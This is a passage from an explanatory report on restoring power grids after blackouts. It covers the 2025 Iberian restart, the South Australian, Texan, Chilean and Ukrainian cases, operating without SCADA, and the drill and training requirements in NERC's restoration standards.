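Because the Basque Country and Catalonia were connected to France, operators there also had to do much less frequency control than a small island requires. They still had to keep the voltage down on lightly loaded lines, and they could not draw more power from France than the connecting lines could carry. The hydro islands had no such support until operators connected them to the rest of the grid.

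### Portugal starts from two plants

REN began with two Portuguese plants, the Castelo de Bode hydro station and the Tapada do Outeiro combined-cycle gas plant. According to SEP, the two islands formed at 16:11 and 17:26. Portugal therefore took more than three and a half hours to form its first island, while Spain had a live substation within ten minutes.

At about 18:30, power from France reached Aldeadávila, a substation on the Portuguese border, by way of northern Spain. Six minutes later Red Eléctrica energised a 220-kilovolt line from there to Pocinho, which allowed REN to synchronise with the European grid. Spain had restored only about 16 percent of its own demand by then.

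Red Eléctrica connected a second and third line to Portugal just before 20:00 and a 400-kilovolt line at 20:47. By 21:37 it had connected two more 400-kilovolt lines, one in the far south and one in Galicia. A line near Badajoz stayed out of service until 13:39 the next day because crews had been working on it when the blackout began and had to hand it back before anyone could energise it.

Portugal's experience shows that a country with working black start plants can begin restoring its grid without a live neighbour, though progress was slow on the first afternoon. Its whole transmission grid was back at 00:22, more than three and a half hours before Spain's, but this doesn't show that starting from a country's own plants is faster. Portugal's grid is much smaller, and it had support from Spanish lines for almost the last six hours.

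### From islands to one grid

The Spanish government's figures for the load recovered show how the restart progressed through the night. Each figure is the load supplied as a percentage of what Red Eléctrica would have expected customers to use at that hour.

| Time | Load supplied (MW) | Share of expected demand | From France (MW) | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:07 | 31 | 0% | 31 | First customers back, at Irún |
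| 16:30 | 1,905 | 8% | 1,375 | First thermal unit connected |
| 18:30 | 3,943 | 16% | 1,685 | Duero and Basque islands joined |
| 19:30 | 5,508 | 22% | 1,654 | First line to Portugal live |
| 20:30 | 9,146 | 35% | 1,685 | Southern, central and Catalan islands joined to the rest |
| 22:30 | 12,751 | 48% | 800 | More than 13 thermal units connected |
| 00:00 | 14,074 | 61% | 312 | 21 thermal units connected |
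| 02:00 | 16,118 | 78% | 20 | Portugal's transmission grid fully restored |
| 04:00 | 16,552 | 87% | 26 | All Spanish transmission substations live |
| 07:00 | 25,794 | 99.95% | 1,057 | Almost all customers back |

Operators added about 3,600 megawatts of load between 16:30 and 19:30, and the same amount again in the next hour. During that hour they connected the Duero island to the south at 19:32, the centre to the south at 19:40, and Catalonia to the Basque Country at 19:53. A larger island can take larger blocks of customers, so these connections probably account for much of the acceleration. More thermal units were also coming online, and the government does not separate the two effects.

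The percentages overstate the progress made later that night. Between 22:30 and 23:30, operators added fewer than 300 megawatts of load, but the share rose from 48 to 55 percent because expected demand was falling as people went to bed. Between 03:00 and 04:00, the share rose by five points although the load did not change. Load then rose by 7,200 megawatts between 05:00 and 07:00, but most of that seems to have been the ordinary morning rise in demand from customers who already had power.

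French support peaked at 1,685 megawatts and fell as Spanish plants came back online. By 01:00 Spain was sending France 102 megawatts. Red Eléctrica stopped using Moroccan support at 02:18.

Spain's shared automatic generation control restarted at 00:06, eleven and a half hours after the collapse. Before that, people had to instruct plants to change their output, with help from the plants' governors and the frequency of the European grid. Only one company took part in the automatic control at first, and three more joined over the next 70 minutes. A cap on the output of renewable, cogeneration and waste plants stayed in place until 07:03, and the electricity market resumed with schedules for 30 April.

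### From live substations to live homes

All of Spain's transmission substations had power again by 04:00, but about 13 percent of expected demand was still not being supplied because distribution companies had not yet reconnected all customers.

Restoration times varied widely by area. Two distribution companies had restored all their customers in Asturias before midnight. Madrid was back at 00:30 according to the government's timeline, although one company did not report all its Madrid supply restored until 12:15 on 29 April. Sparsely populated areas were harder to restore because companies there have to bring back more substations, farther apart, to serve the same demand. Red Eléctrica and REN ended the state of emergency at 14:36 on 29 April, 26 hours after the collapse.

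News reports usually say that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The Portugal News (2026), citing the panel, describes these figures as the time taken to regain the grid connection. A household at the end of a rural line in Galicia could easily have waited longer.

### What failed, and how people got around it

Several plants required to provide black starts could not do so stably. According to the Spanish government, they joined the system only after power had reached them from another island, usually one fed by an interconnector. This made it slower to build what the government calls the "skeleton" of the grid, the live lines and plants from which operators could later supply customers. Power Peak Digest also mentions initial black start attempts that failed.

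A plant may start successfully and then fail to hold its island steady, for instance because its voltage regulator works well on a large grid but badly on a small one. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened in Spain, because the government withheld the names of the plants and most of the detail. It had gathered its evidence from companies that cooperated voluntarily. It asked 67 companies for permission to publish their data. One agreed outright, six refused and 57 did not give express permission. The public therefore doesn't know whether the fault lay with the machines, their settings or the people running them, which is the information most needed to decide what to test.

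The interconnectors also had problems. Power from Morocco first arrived at 13:04 but then cut out unexpectedly. When it returned at 14:34, operators had to restart the southern island, having lost up to an hour and a half of work there. The islands fed from France kept growing in the meantime. Because there were several islands, the failure of one did not force operators to restart the whole country's restoration.

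Power lines and breakers also had faults. At 21:39 a breaker at Cartelle, in Galicia, failed to connect the second of two 400-kilovolt lines to Lindoso in Portugal. The first was already live, along with five other cross-border lines, so Portugal did not need the second immediately. Red Eléctrica connected it at 02:37, after the fault was cleared.

Repeated failures mattered more at the nuclear plants, where CSN found that some lines lost power again after it was restored. According to the Spanish government's timeline, all the plants had confirmed by 14:46, little more than two hours after the collapse, that outside power for their own equipment was guaranteed. CSN's figure is much longer, at 5 to 15 hours, probably because CSN counted only power that lasted, while the government counted power when it first arrived.

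In the distribution networks, remote control failed at several substations even after they had voltage and the companies had permission to connect customers. The companies sent crews to operate the equipment by hand. The government does not give a cause. Flat batteries are one possibility, since some substations were without power for well beyond the eight hours that North American companies typically design their substation batteries to last. Part of Spain's recovery therefore depended on having enough people who could drive to a substation, find the right switch and operate it safely.

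The Spanish government counts communications trouble among the causes of delay. Control centres had difficulty reaching their crews in the field, and in some cases Red Eléctrica's control centre had difficulty reaching the distribution companies. The loss of remote control made this worse, because crews then needed a working phone or radio to know which switch to close and when. The companies eventually restored contact.

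### What was planned and what was improvised

Much of the restoration followed arrangements made in advance, so control room staff did not have to come up with the idea of building islands and joining them. The Spanish government describes the French help at Hernani and Vic as "planned" support, and the hydro plants belonged to zone plans that their owners had already agreed with Red Eléctrica.

Red Eléctrica gave its own account of the restoration in a documentary released for the first anniversary of the blackout. *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), the company's announcement of the film, says that Red Eléctrica activated its restoration plans immediately. Its staff describe the work as "a very complex puzzle", finished in record time with more than 7,000 remote switching operations. According to apd.cat's *Red Eléctrica denies failures in the blackout* (2026), the company uses the film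 to call the restoration a "success" and to reject any responsibility for the collapse. Its staff are the best witnesses to what happened in the control room, but they had little reason to dwell on mistakes.

The 7,000 operations are still the clearest sign of how much the transmission side depended on working remote control. If staff carried them all out before 04:00, when the last transmission substation came back, they averaged one every eight seconds for fifteen hours. Crews driving from site to site could not have matched that pace. It also suggests that most of the switching was routine, such as opening every breaker at a dead substation or closing a series of them along a planned path, because staff would not have had time to deliberate over each operation.

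Probably far fewer choices called for judgment. An operator had to decide, for example, when the southern island was steady enough to join to the Duero, and how much load Madrid could take at nine in the evening, after more than eight hours without normal supply. When a black start plant couldn't hold its island, someone had to choose between letting its staff try again and waiting for a line from elsewhere. Someone also had to rebuild the south after the Moroccan supply failed. A plan can guide each of these decisions, but planners can't know in advance which plant will fail or how steady an island will be at 19:30.

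How often the operators had to use their own judgement, and how well they used it, is much harder to establish. Red Eléctrica does not divide its 7,000 operations into those that followed the zone plans and those that departed from them, and the government's timeline shows when each join was made but not why. The closest evidence is CSN's finding that staff restoring power to the nuclear plants had to keep adapting a procedure written for a smaller event. A fuller answer would need the control-room recordings, or at least a comparison of the switching log with the plans. It would also need an account of what the operators had rehearsed, because an operator following a familiar drill and one improvising could leave the same entry in the log.

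Most of Spain's early supply came from its neighbours, through lines to a strong, stable grid, so operators had less of the hardest frequency control to do that afternoon. The restart is therefore good evidence that people could coordinate many grid islands, thousands of switching operations and two countries under pressure, but weaker evidence that they could have restarted Spain from its own hydro plants alone, because several of the designated plants needed outside power before they could contribute.

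### What the panel credited and recommended

pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* reports that the panel credited the speed to comprehensive restoration procedures and fallback arrangements. Red Eléctrica, in its own analysis, stresses that France and Morocco stayed live. The load figures make a strong case for the French lines in particular, at least during the first afternoon. The two explanations fit together, though, because a live line is much more useful when both sides have agreed beforehand how to use it.

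ENTSO-E's briefing groups the panel's recommendations for future restorations under black start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. According to Digital Substation, the panel wants mandatory black start tests every three years and after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulator or protection. European rules already require tests at least every three years, so the requirement to test after changes is the more important addition. Without it, a plant whose regulator is adjusted two months after a test could run for almost three years before the next one. If settings caused the failures in Spain, a test after such changes could have caught them.

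The panel also wants communications to keep working for at least 24 hours, according to Particle News. Twenty-four hours would have covered the 15 and a half hours it took to restore Spain's transmission grid and the 18 and a half it took to restore nearly all demand, but would have ended two hours before the emergency did.

The Spanish government's committee proposed penalties for plants that fail to provide the restoration service they owe, and rules that let newer technologies offer black starts. Distribution companies would have to include remote control and telecommunications in their investment plans, and critical operators would need backup communications such as satellite phones. The committee also proposed updating the restoration procedure with lessons from the day of the blackout, but didn't specify those lessons.

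Training for control-room operators is not among the four headings in ENTSO-E's briefing, and the committee does not single it out in its proposals for the restoration procedure. Both concentrate on equipment, obligations and communications, understandably, because the known failures were there. A black start test could reveal that a hydro plant can't hold its voltage, but it would give the operator little practice in deciding what to do when that plant fails, the Moroccan line drops out and a distribution company isn't answering the phone.

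## When units, control systems or telephones fail

A restoration plan depends on black start units starting, a SCADA system that lets operators see and switch equipment from the control room, and people being able to talk to each other. Spain had trouble with all three in April 2025, but live lines from France made up for much of the trouble. Other blackouts, and one near miss, show what operators do when one of these fails and which problems skill cannot fix.

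### A plant that had passed its tests

South Australia lost its whole grid at 16:18 Australian Eastern Standard Time on 28 September 2016. Tornadoes had damaged three transmission lines, nine wind farms cut their output because of a protection setting, and the overloaded interconnector to Victoria disconnected. The frequency then fell by about 6 hertz per second, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by the grid operator, AEMO. At that rate, it takes half a second to fall from 50 hertz to 47, below which generators no longer have to stay connected. No control-room operator could have reacted in time, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

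By 16:30 AEMO and ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, had agreed to work on restoring power along two routes at once. One began at Quarantine, a gas plant under contract to provide black starts. The other brought power from Victoria over the Heywood interconnector, which was still live at the Victorian end. Both led to the large power stations on Torrens Island, near Adelaide. AEMO wanted separate routes in case one ran into difficulty, as the Quarantine route soon did.

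Quarantine restarts in two stages. A small unit supplies the large one, and only the large one can energise the transformers that lead to the 275-kilovolt network. The small unit started, and by 17:13 it was sending a little power to Torrens Island. But when ElectraNet connected the small unit to the large one, the large unit's breaker tripped. Each attempt to close the breaker used energy stored in its mechanism, which ran out after three attempts. ElectraNet staff then had to go to the switchyard to reset the breaker, which they did the next morning.

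The breaker was working properly and had tripped because of transformer inrush. In the tests, ElectraNet had closed the breakers between the two units before starting the small one, so the voltage on the large unit's transformers built up gradually. On the day, its staff used a different procedure, written for real blackouts, in which the small unit was already at full voltage when they closed the last breaker.

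The difference came from a precaution to protect customers' equipment from abnormal voltages. The test procedure called for opening an isolator, a switch that staff can operate only when there is no voltage on either side. That was practical in a test but not in a real restart, so the blackout procedure called for opening breakers instead. AEMO had copies of both, but neither its testing staff nor those at Origin Energy, the plant's operator, knew that the procedures differed.

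AEMO (2016) had reported earlier that both of the state's contracted black start plants passed their tests that year, but the test at Quarantine used a switching order that operators would not use in a blackout. ElectraNet's operators followed their written instructions, so more practice with those instructions would not have helped. Someone who recognised inrush after the first trip might have suggested stopping the small unit, closing the breakers and starting again from zero volts. That would have required detailed knowledge of the plant and the network, and a few minutes to think. ElectraNet later agreed to use a sequence like the one in the tests, and it worked on 29 October.

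On the day, Origin Energy offered to run several of its small units together in place of the large one. AEMO declined because nobody had tested the arrangement and the risks were unknown. That was probably the right decision while Victoria's grid was still live. Without a live neighbouring grid, the same operators might have had to take the risk.

Operators began switching along the Victorian route at 17:23 and reached Torrens Island 65 minutes later. The first customers had power again by about 19:00. AEMO estimates that if Quarantine had worked, the Torrens Island units could have begun restarting about an hour earlier. At about 20:40 operators stopped reconnecting customers because the interconnector was carrying around 100 megawatts more than its 300-megawatt limit. They resumed at about 21:15, when Torrens Island could supply more.

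By midnight, South Australia had restored 80 to 90 percent of the load that its damaged network could serve. In AEMO's comparison with other blackouts, Turkey restored 80 percent of its load in 6.5 hours in 2015, and Hawaii took 15 hours to restore the same share in 2008. South Australia's restart was therefore not unusually slow, although neither contracted plant provided the service it was paid for. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found no specific breach of the rules in the restoration.

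Quarantine was one of several plants that operators could not use, and the others had quite different problems.

| Plant | What went wrong | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, large unit | Inrush tripped its breaker | A different switching order, then a crew to reset the breaker |
| Mintaro | Emergency diesel generator failed after five seconds, probably because of lightning | A replacement generator |
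| Dry Creek | Faults in the switchboards that supply its own equipment | Repairs at the plant |
| Osborne | Already out of service | Completion of maintenance |
| Port Lincoln | Two of three units tripped in the storm, and the third could not hold the frequency | Repairs and adjustments |

Mintaro was the other contracted black start plant. Its diesel generator had a burnt-out winding, which nobody could have fixed that evening. The failure didn't delay the restoration, because Mintaro was too small and too far away to restart Torrens Island alone.

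Generating units can start successfully and still fail hours later, as happened at Port Lincoln. All three units there ran without trouble in a test the day before the blackout. On the night of the blackout, they restored power to the town at 19:15 and supplied it as an island for more than five hours. Two tripped at 00:53, and staff shut down the third because it could not control the frequency alone. It did not return to service until 15:05 on 30 September, about a day and a half later, and the frequency problems continued after that.

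Field crews also had to inspect the lines north of Adelaide before anyone could energise them, because some had fallen across roads. High winds grounded the helicopters, so crews patrolled on the ground. The first line to Davenport, the substation that serves the state's northern industry, returned to service at 12:15 the next day. Operators could use the lines that patrols found undamaged, but collapsed towers needed days of construction work, and the last customers waited until 11 October for power.

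### Cold plants and missing gas

In February 2021, operators in Texas had minutes to act and prevented a blackout of the whole grid. A winter storm had disabled generators across the state. These outages averaged 34,000 megawatts for more than two days, nearly half of the Texas grid's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered 20,000 megawatts of rolling blackouts to prevent a collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

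The skill that mattered was deciding early enough to cut customers off, and then cutting off enough of them. After a total blackout, operators would have had to restart the grid in the same cold, with some of the equipment for it out of action. FERC's staff presentation *Item A-3* notes that the inquiry found some black start units became unavailable during the storm.

That finding led to a second study, FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023). Its team reviewed documents from nine volunteer participants in the electricity and gas industries and discussed the documents with them. Most of the Texan black start units burn natural gas. The gas industry needs electricity to process gas and push it through pipelines, so a blackout could cut off the fuel these units need to restart the grid. ERCOT had used simulations to confirm that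 it had enough black start units, but it had assumed that gas would keep flowing to them.

Some units can burn oil stored on site instead. One participant reported limits, such as having to run on gas before switching to oil or needing outside power to start on oil. A unit with either limit cannot provide a black start once the gas stops, unless someone brings it another source of power. ERCOT planned to require enough oil for 72 hours at full output in contracts from 2024, with exemptions if it could not find enough plants that complied. Even then, units often burn oil faster than trucks can replace it. One company rebuilt its delivery ramps so several trucks could unload at once.

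The study also found that knowledge was lacking about which plants could control an island. On an island, one unit usually runs in isochronous mode rather than on droop, so it keeps adjusting its output until the frequency returns to its target. A transmission company told the study team that nobody had a verified list of generators that could do this if a contracted black start unit failed. The company had also had difficulty with plants whose staff were unfamiliar with the mode. Texas approved a rule in October 2023 that requires plant owners to report whether their units have this ability, but plant staff still have to know how to run a unit that way.

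Several companies had already changed how they prepare for cold weather. One added more glycol to its heating systems. Another installed its portable heaters permanently so that nobody could forget to put them out. Some replaced staff rounds, made about every two hours, with sensors that continuously report the temperature of critical equipment. FERC and NERC found that this frees staff for other work during a storm. This kind of automation seems to do little harm to people's ability to restart a grid.

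The same problem occurred outside Texas during a storm in December 2022, when 155 black start units in the eastern United States had outages, reduced output or failed starts. Of these, 119 burned gas. NERC says the units with outages totaled about 19,000 megawatts. These figures cover several days, so they don't show how many units would have been unavailable at any one moment. They do suggest that even if a plan lists plenty of black start units, too few may work in the weather most likely to cause a blackout.

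NERC's recommendations include starting units on their backup fuel, in extreme cold where possible, and practising cold-weather restarts on the training simulator. NERC also wants companies to check how a plant would get permission to exceed its pollution limits during a blackout. Otherwise, a working generator could sit idle while its owner tried to reach an environmental agency that had also lost power.

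When local units fail, people can sometimes arrange help from a neighbouring network. One Texan plant can start on power from a neighbouring grid and then switch back to the Texas grid. Mexico has supported the Texas grid under a verbal agreement, with no contract specifying how much help it would give. After a hurricane, one transmission company set up temporary connections to supply some of a neighbour's customers. These arrangements depend on people who know whom to call and what the two networks can safely carry. Those people can do much less if there is no gas in the pipeline and no live grid nearby.

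### When the control room cannot see or switch

Chile lost its national grid at 15:16 on 25 February 2025. Hoy Día reported that the head of the national coordinator, which directs the grid, attributed the blackout to an unwanted operation of one transmission line's control and protection systems. The blackout cut power to the Cerro Navia substation, where the transmission company Transelec has its main control centre and its SCADA system gathers all the company's real-time data. Communication links failed and signals degraded while operators carried out the restoration plan.

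This kind of failure slows a restart even if every generator works. An operator who cannot see whether a breaker has closed has to call someone who can, then wait for the answer before taking the next step. Chile still restored 90 percent of household demand by midnight, according to the coordinator's figures. People at plants and substations can supply missing readings, but control-room skill cannot restart a computer that has no power. That depends on backup power and a second site that the same fault will not disable.

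In December 2015, a cyberattack left distribution companies in Ukraine without the remote control they relied on. Customers had power again within hours because crews drove to the substations and knew how to close the breakers by hand.

The national transmission grid was still running when the Ukrainian crews restored power, which it would not be in a black start. Closing a breaker connected a town to a strong supply, so nobody had to work out whether ten more megawatts would stall the only generator. The Ukrainian case is good evidence that crews can do the work of remote switching by hand, but much weaker evidence that they could build an island from nothing without SCADA.

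### How eight North American companies would manage

FERC worked with staff from NERC and its regional bodies to study the harder problem of restoring a grid without SCADA (FERC, 2017). Two reasons for the study were the Ukrainian attack and FERC and NERC's *Report on the Entity Joint Review of Restoration and Recovery Plans* (2016), which reviewed nine companies' plans and recommended further work on the loss of SCADA.

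The team chose eight companies with major responsibilities for the grid, preferring those that had been through blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters. It read their plans, visited them and asked what they would do in five situations. In the mildest, some substations had stopped sending data. In another, the restart had taken so long that the batteries at many substations had run out, cutting off their data too. The other three were the loss of SCADA or the energy management system, the loss of the data link between control centres, and a failure of the control system at a generator needed for the restart.

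All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but they expected the work to take longer and need more people. A full restoration after a widespread blackout could already take more than a day, and losing SCADA would extend it. FERC does not estimate how many extra hours or staff would be needed. The companies were also assessing themselves, and they were volunteers the team had selected partly for their competence, so a typical company might do worse.

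A rough calculation shows why the work would need so many people. Suppose the first part of the restored grid runs through 20 substations and each needs someone present day and night. On 12-hour shifts, which most of the eight companies use, that takes 40 people, or 80 if nobody works alone. If staff at each site phone in readings every 15 minutes and a call lasts two minutes, the control room has to handle 160 minutes of calls every hour, which would keep three people busy almost full time.

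Switching adds more calls. If each of the 7,000 remote operations in Spain's restoration had needed a three-minute call to a crew, the calls would have taken 350 hours in total, or about 23 calls at once for fifteen hours. Crews can perform several operations on one instruction, so the actual total would be lower.

The companies would move staff around so that fewer were needed. Some would send a skilled switching crew to a substation, then replace it with someone who only had to read the meters, so that the crew could move on. The replacement might normally maintain transmission lines or work on construction projects. One company had found that such people needed regular refresher training, and one had made videos of particular substations for staff who did not usually work there. Joining two islands would still be a job for specialists, such as the staff who look after protective relays.

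Even reading a meter is less simple than it sounds. Substation meters usually show current in amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts. For a three-phase line, the conversion starts from

S = √3 × V × I

where S is the apparent power, V the voltage between two of the line's wires and I the current. A reading of 400 amperes means about 159 megavolt-amperes on a 230-kilovolt line, but only 80 on a 115-kilovolt one. Operators keep reference tables so that they don't have to work this out under pressure, but they still need to know which line the caller is looking at.

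Control room staff would go back to paper. Some companies assign people as "pinners", who mark on a printed diagram which breakers are closed and which lines are live. Others use magnetic markers on a wall map. Staff would use spreadsheets to track the spare generating capacity on each island and how much load it could take next. One recommended practice is to keep a laminated copy in case the computers are unavailable. Frequency would cause less trouble, because plant staff already measure and control it with their own equipment and can report it by phone.

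Engineers could also compare readings from the field with simulations they had run beforehand. If the operators had to depart from the plan, the engineers could enter the latest readings into a separate computer model and test the next step. This works while the island is small. As islands join, the model needs more readings than people can easily collect by phone, and the automatic tools that estimate flows and test for the next failure become more important. Those tools depend on SCADA, and AI that used the same data would presumably fail with them.

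For that reason, some companies might deliberately keep their islands apart. Joining them normally makes the grid stronger, but it also means that one mistake can black out a larger area. If a cyberattack caused the blackout and nobody knew whether it was over, keeping the islands separate could be safer. The companies would have to weigh that against slower restoration for customers, and their decision could change as the restoration went on.

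Some measurements may survive the loss of SCADA. Many large substations have phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltage and current with precise time stamps, and most of the companies receive their data through a separate system. One company's reliability coordinator can use this data to look for small islands of the grid that are still running after a collapse. If these sensors fail too, someone has to decide which to repair first.

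*Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI to help with that decision. A language model, GPT-4o mini, runs an optimisation program that chooses which sensors to repair next. The model then explains the choice, and the operator approves or changes it. In simulations of two standard test networks, with 30 and 57 nodes, the results were comparable to a conventional optimisation's. However, the method assumes that the operator already knows which parts of the network are connected, which crews may still be finding out early in a restart without SCADA.

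### Why telephones are the hardest to replace

People can do much of SCADA's work as long as they can talk to the control room. When they can't, a crew at a working breaker doesn't know whether closing it would restore a town or bring down the island. Losing both remote control and telephones is therefore far worse than losing either alone, and it can easily happen because both may depend on the same cables or power supply. In Spain, crews had to do the work of failed remote control while contact with them was also unreliable.

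Companies prepare by keeping several ways to talk. One recommended order is landline, then private radio or another wireless system, then satellite phone. Ordinary mobile networks may be overloaded in a large emergency. Satellite phones may run short of capacity when many people use them at once, and the delay on the line makes conversation awkward. All the companies in FERC's study that relied on wireless backup for their field crews owned and maintained those systems themselves, so they would not have to wait for a phone company to make repairs.

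Staff also need to know whom to call, and some companies program the important numbers into their satellite phones in advance. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) notes that communication channels for a particular emergency are often improvised, although earlier agreements help. A lineman who takes orders from a distribution control centre in an ordinary storm may have to take them from transmission operators during a black start. One company trains its field crews specifically for that change.

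Backup communications and the generators at critical substations need fuel, and many companies have contracts for priority deliveries. One company warned FERC's team that the fuel depot also needs backup power, because otherwise it can't pump diesel into the delivery trucks. The trucks may also be stuck behind electric garage doors.

If the control room can't reach a black start plant, the plant's staff can still take a few steps on their own. At one company, they start their unit after a system-wide blackout and bring it up to speed, but don't connect it to the grid until the transmission operator tells them to. This saves time and is reasonably safe. Going further would mean energising a line without knowing whether it was damaged, whether a crew was working on it, or what was connected at the other end, and even highly skilled plant staff would have no way to find out.

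All eight companies had backup communications, but only some had staff use them in restoration drills, which is a better test than checking that the phones turn on. Restoration drills without SCADA were rarer. The companies trained operators to cope with its loss during normal operation, but FERC found that most had not included that loss in their restoration exercises. The few that had discovered practical needs their plans had missed, such as better forms for recording meter readings and security escorts for crews sent to substations.

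## What North American rules make operators rehearse

Restoration drills without SCADA are rare partly because neither of North America's two restoration standards requires them. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* applies to grid operators, plant operators and the field crews who help with a restart, and *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* applies to reliability coordinators. Both set how often people must train and take part in drills, but whoever runs the drill chooses the scenario.

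Before the August 2003 blackout, American utilities wrote restoration plans voluntarily. Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005, and FERC approved the first set in 2007. NERC's board adopted the present restoration standards in February 2017. One of these, EOP-005-3, took effect on 1 April 2019, according to NSUARB's list *Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement* (2025). NSUARB, Nova Scotia's utility regulator, also enforces the standard.

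No replacement seems close. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the body that oversees the standards in Texas, lists the standards due to take effect up to October 2029, and none of them replaces either restoration standard. The August draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists nine drafting projects that NERC means to finish before it overhauls its standards process in 2027, and none of them covers restoration. NERC has also put off its ten-year reviews of older standards until the overhaul is complete, so the 2017 wording could stay in force for some years.

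### The plan and the check on it

Under EOP-005-3, each grid operator must have a restoration plan that its reliability coordinator has approved. The plan must list the black start units, the cranking paths, the first switching steps along them, and the limits for voltage and frequency. It must also explain how staff will get outside power to nuclear plants, rejoin separated areas and hand control back to the balancing authority, the body that matches generation to demand in normal operation. The plan covers the restart until frequency and voltage no longer determine which customers operators reconnect next.

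Grid operators must review the plan every year and keep a copy in both the main and the backup control room. If a permanent change to the network affects their ability to carry out the plan, they must submit a revised version, either before a planned change or within 90 days after an unplanned one. A black start plant's operator has 24 hours to report a change that affects the unit's part in the plan.

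In their 2016 review of restoration plans, FERC and NERC recommended that long temporary changes should also require a plan update. NERC (2017) kept the word "permanent" when it asked FERC to approve the new standards, because it wanted to spare companies an update for every maintenance or construction job. That is reasonable, but a transformer on a cranking path can then be out for repair for eight months while the written plan still routes power through it, so the operator on shift has to know that the transformer is out.

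At least every five years, the grid operator must also analyse real events, run simulations or carry out tests to verify that the plan would work. The check must show that the black start units can supply the cranking paths, and that enough load and generation are in the right places to control voltage and frequency.

All nine companies in the 2016 review used computer simulations for this. They typically simulated the switching along the main and alternative paths, the loss of one black start unit, and a short circuit late in the restart. They had less reason to simulate a short circuit early on, since it would probably trip the only generator. Companies with a target time for restoring their grid aimed for 7 to 16 hours, assuming little went wrong. Most of the nine had needed longer in simulations.

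FERC and NERC wanted companies to repeat the verification after any significant change, such as a new black start unit or a different cranking path. The nine companies already did this voluntarily. EOP-005-3 still sets only the five-year deadline, so a less careful company could rely for years on a path that no engineer has simulated. Even a perfect simulation shows only that the steps are electrically possible, and the engineers who run it can spend a week on a problem that an operator would have to settle in ten minutes.

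### How far a test of a black start unit goes

Each black start unit must be tested at least once every three calendar years. Staff usually have to start it without support from the grid and then energise a bus, the set of conductors to which a plant's lines connect. The grid operator decides how long the test must last. If staff can't energise the bus during the test, they may instead confirm that the unit could do it, for instance by checking the relay that closes the breaker.

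A dead bus is an easy load because it is short and produces almost no reactive power, whereas the 100-kilometre line in the earlier example produced 61 MVAr. A unit could pass this test and still lose control of its voltage as soon as an operator connected the cranking path. The standard doesn't require anyone to start another plant's pumps or reconnect customers during the test either.

FERC and NERC recommended studying wider tests that would check whether a unit can energise the equipment the plan relies on. They asked whether such tests would be practical on a grid that has to keep running. They also asked whether stricter tests could affect which units companies name as black start units, presumably because some owners would rather withdraw a unit than pay for the testing.

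The nine companies also did not typically test black start units in extreme temperatures, because they needed those units to meet demand. During a cold spell in the US Southwest in February 2011, ten black start units were unavailable, accounting for 687 of the region's 1,150 megawatts of black start capacity, or 60 percent. A test in mild weather would probably not have predicted this.

### Training, certificates and hours

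Grid companies must train their control-room operators in restoration every year. The training must cover the restoration plan, priorities, building cranking paths, synchronising, and returning control to the balancing authority. Reliability coordinators must also train their control-room staff every year, on their coordinating role and on reconnecting the wider grid. The restoration standards set no minimum hours for either group.

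Members of field switching crews must get at least two hours of training every two calendar years if they have "unique tasks" in the restoration plan, meaning tasks outside their normal work. NERC lets companies decide which tasks are unique. A company might reason that closing a breaker is the same job in a blackout as on any other day, even though the conditions can be very different. A crew that did nothing else would then need no restoration training.

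The staff who start a black start unit must also get two hours of training every two calendar years, covering the plant's starting procedure and how to coordinate with the grid operator.

Two more standards cover training in general. PER-003-2 requires the people who run the grid in real time to hold a NERC certificate, earned by passing an exam. PER-005-2 requires companies to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, train people to do them, and verify at least once that each person can do their assigned tasks. Companies that control lines whose overload could set off cascading outages must also use a simulator or similar technology for emergency training.

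EOP-008-2, which FERC approved along with the two restoration standards, covers the loss of a control centre. Companies must have a plan for running the grid from elsewhere, test it every year, and show that the backup works for at least two continuous hours. Some of the nine companies in the 2016 review went further and temporarily moved their operations to the backup site, which can reveal problems that a paper exercise would miss. This is good preparation for a restart without the main control room, but the grid stays live during the exercise.

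| Who or what | Required activity | How often | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators at grid companies | Restoration training on five topics | Every year | None |
| Control-room operators at reliability coordinators | Restoration training on two topics | Every year | None |
| Field crews with unique tasks | Restoration training | Every two calendar years | 2 hours |
| Staff who start black start units | Training on the plan and starting procedure | Every two calendar years | 2 hours |
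| Reliability coordinator | Drill, exercise or simulation | Twice a calendar year | None |
| Grid and plant operators named in the plans | Invitation to one of these | Every two calendar years | None |
| Backup for the control centre | Test | Every year | 2 hours |
| Black start unit | Start the unit and energise a bus | Every three calendar years | Grid operator decides |
| Restoration plan | Verification | Every five years | None |

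Because the restoration standards guarantee control-room operators no particular number of hours, the total depends on the employer. Suppose a company gives each operator an eight-hour restoration class every year. It joins one eight-hour drill every two years, and half of its operators take part while the others run the real grid. The average operator then gets

8 + (8 × ½ × ½) = 10 hours a year.

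That is about 0.6 percent of an 1,800-hour working year. An employer that sent everyone to two drills a year would give each operator 24 hours, or 1.3 percent. If a company held a two-hour class and left some operators out of the drill, those operators would get only two hours. The restoration standards appear to allow all three. Operators also study to keep their certificates, and some of that study may cover restoration, but much of it can be about other things.

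Field crews must average one hour of training a year. If their company counts in fixed two-year blocks, a worker could train in January 2025 and not again until December 2028, almost four years later, and apparently still meet the requirement. Whether any of these intervals is short enough depends on how quickly the skill fades.

### A drill from start to finish

Each reliability coordinator must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations every calendar year. Together, the 11 reliability coordinators in NERC's 2025 survey must hold at least 22 a year. Companies must take part if the coordinator asks.

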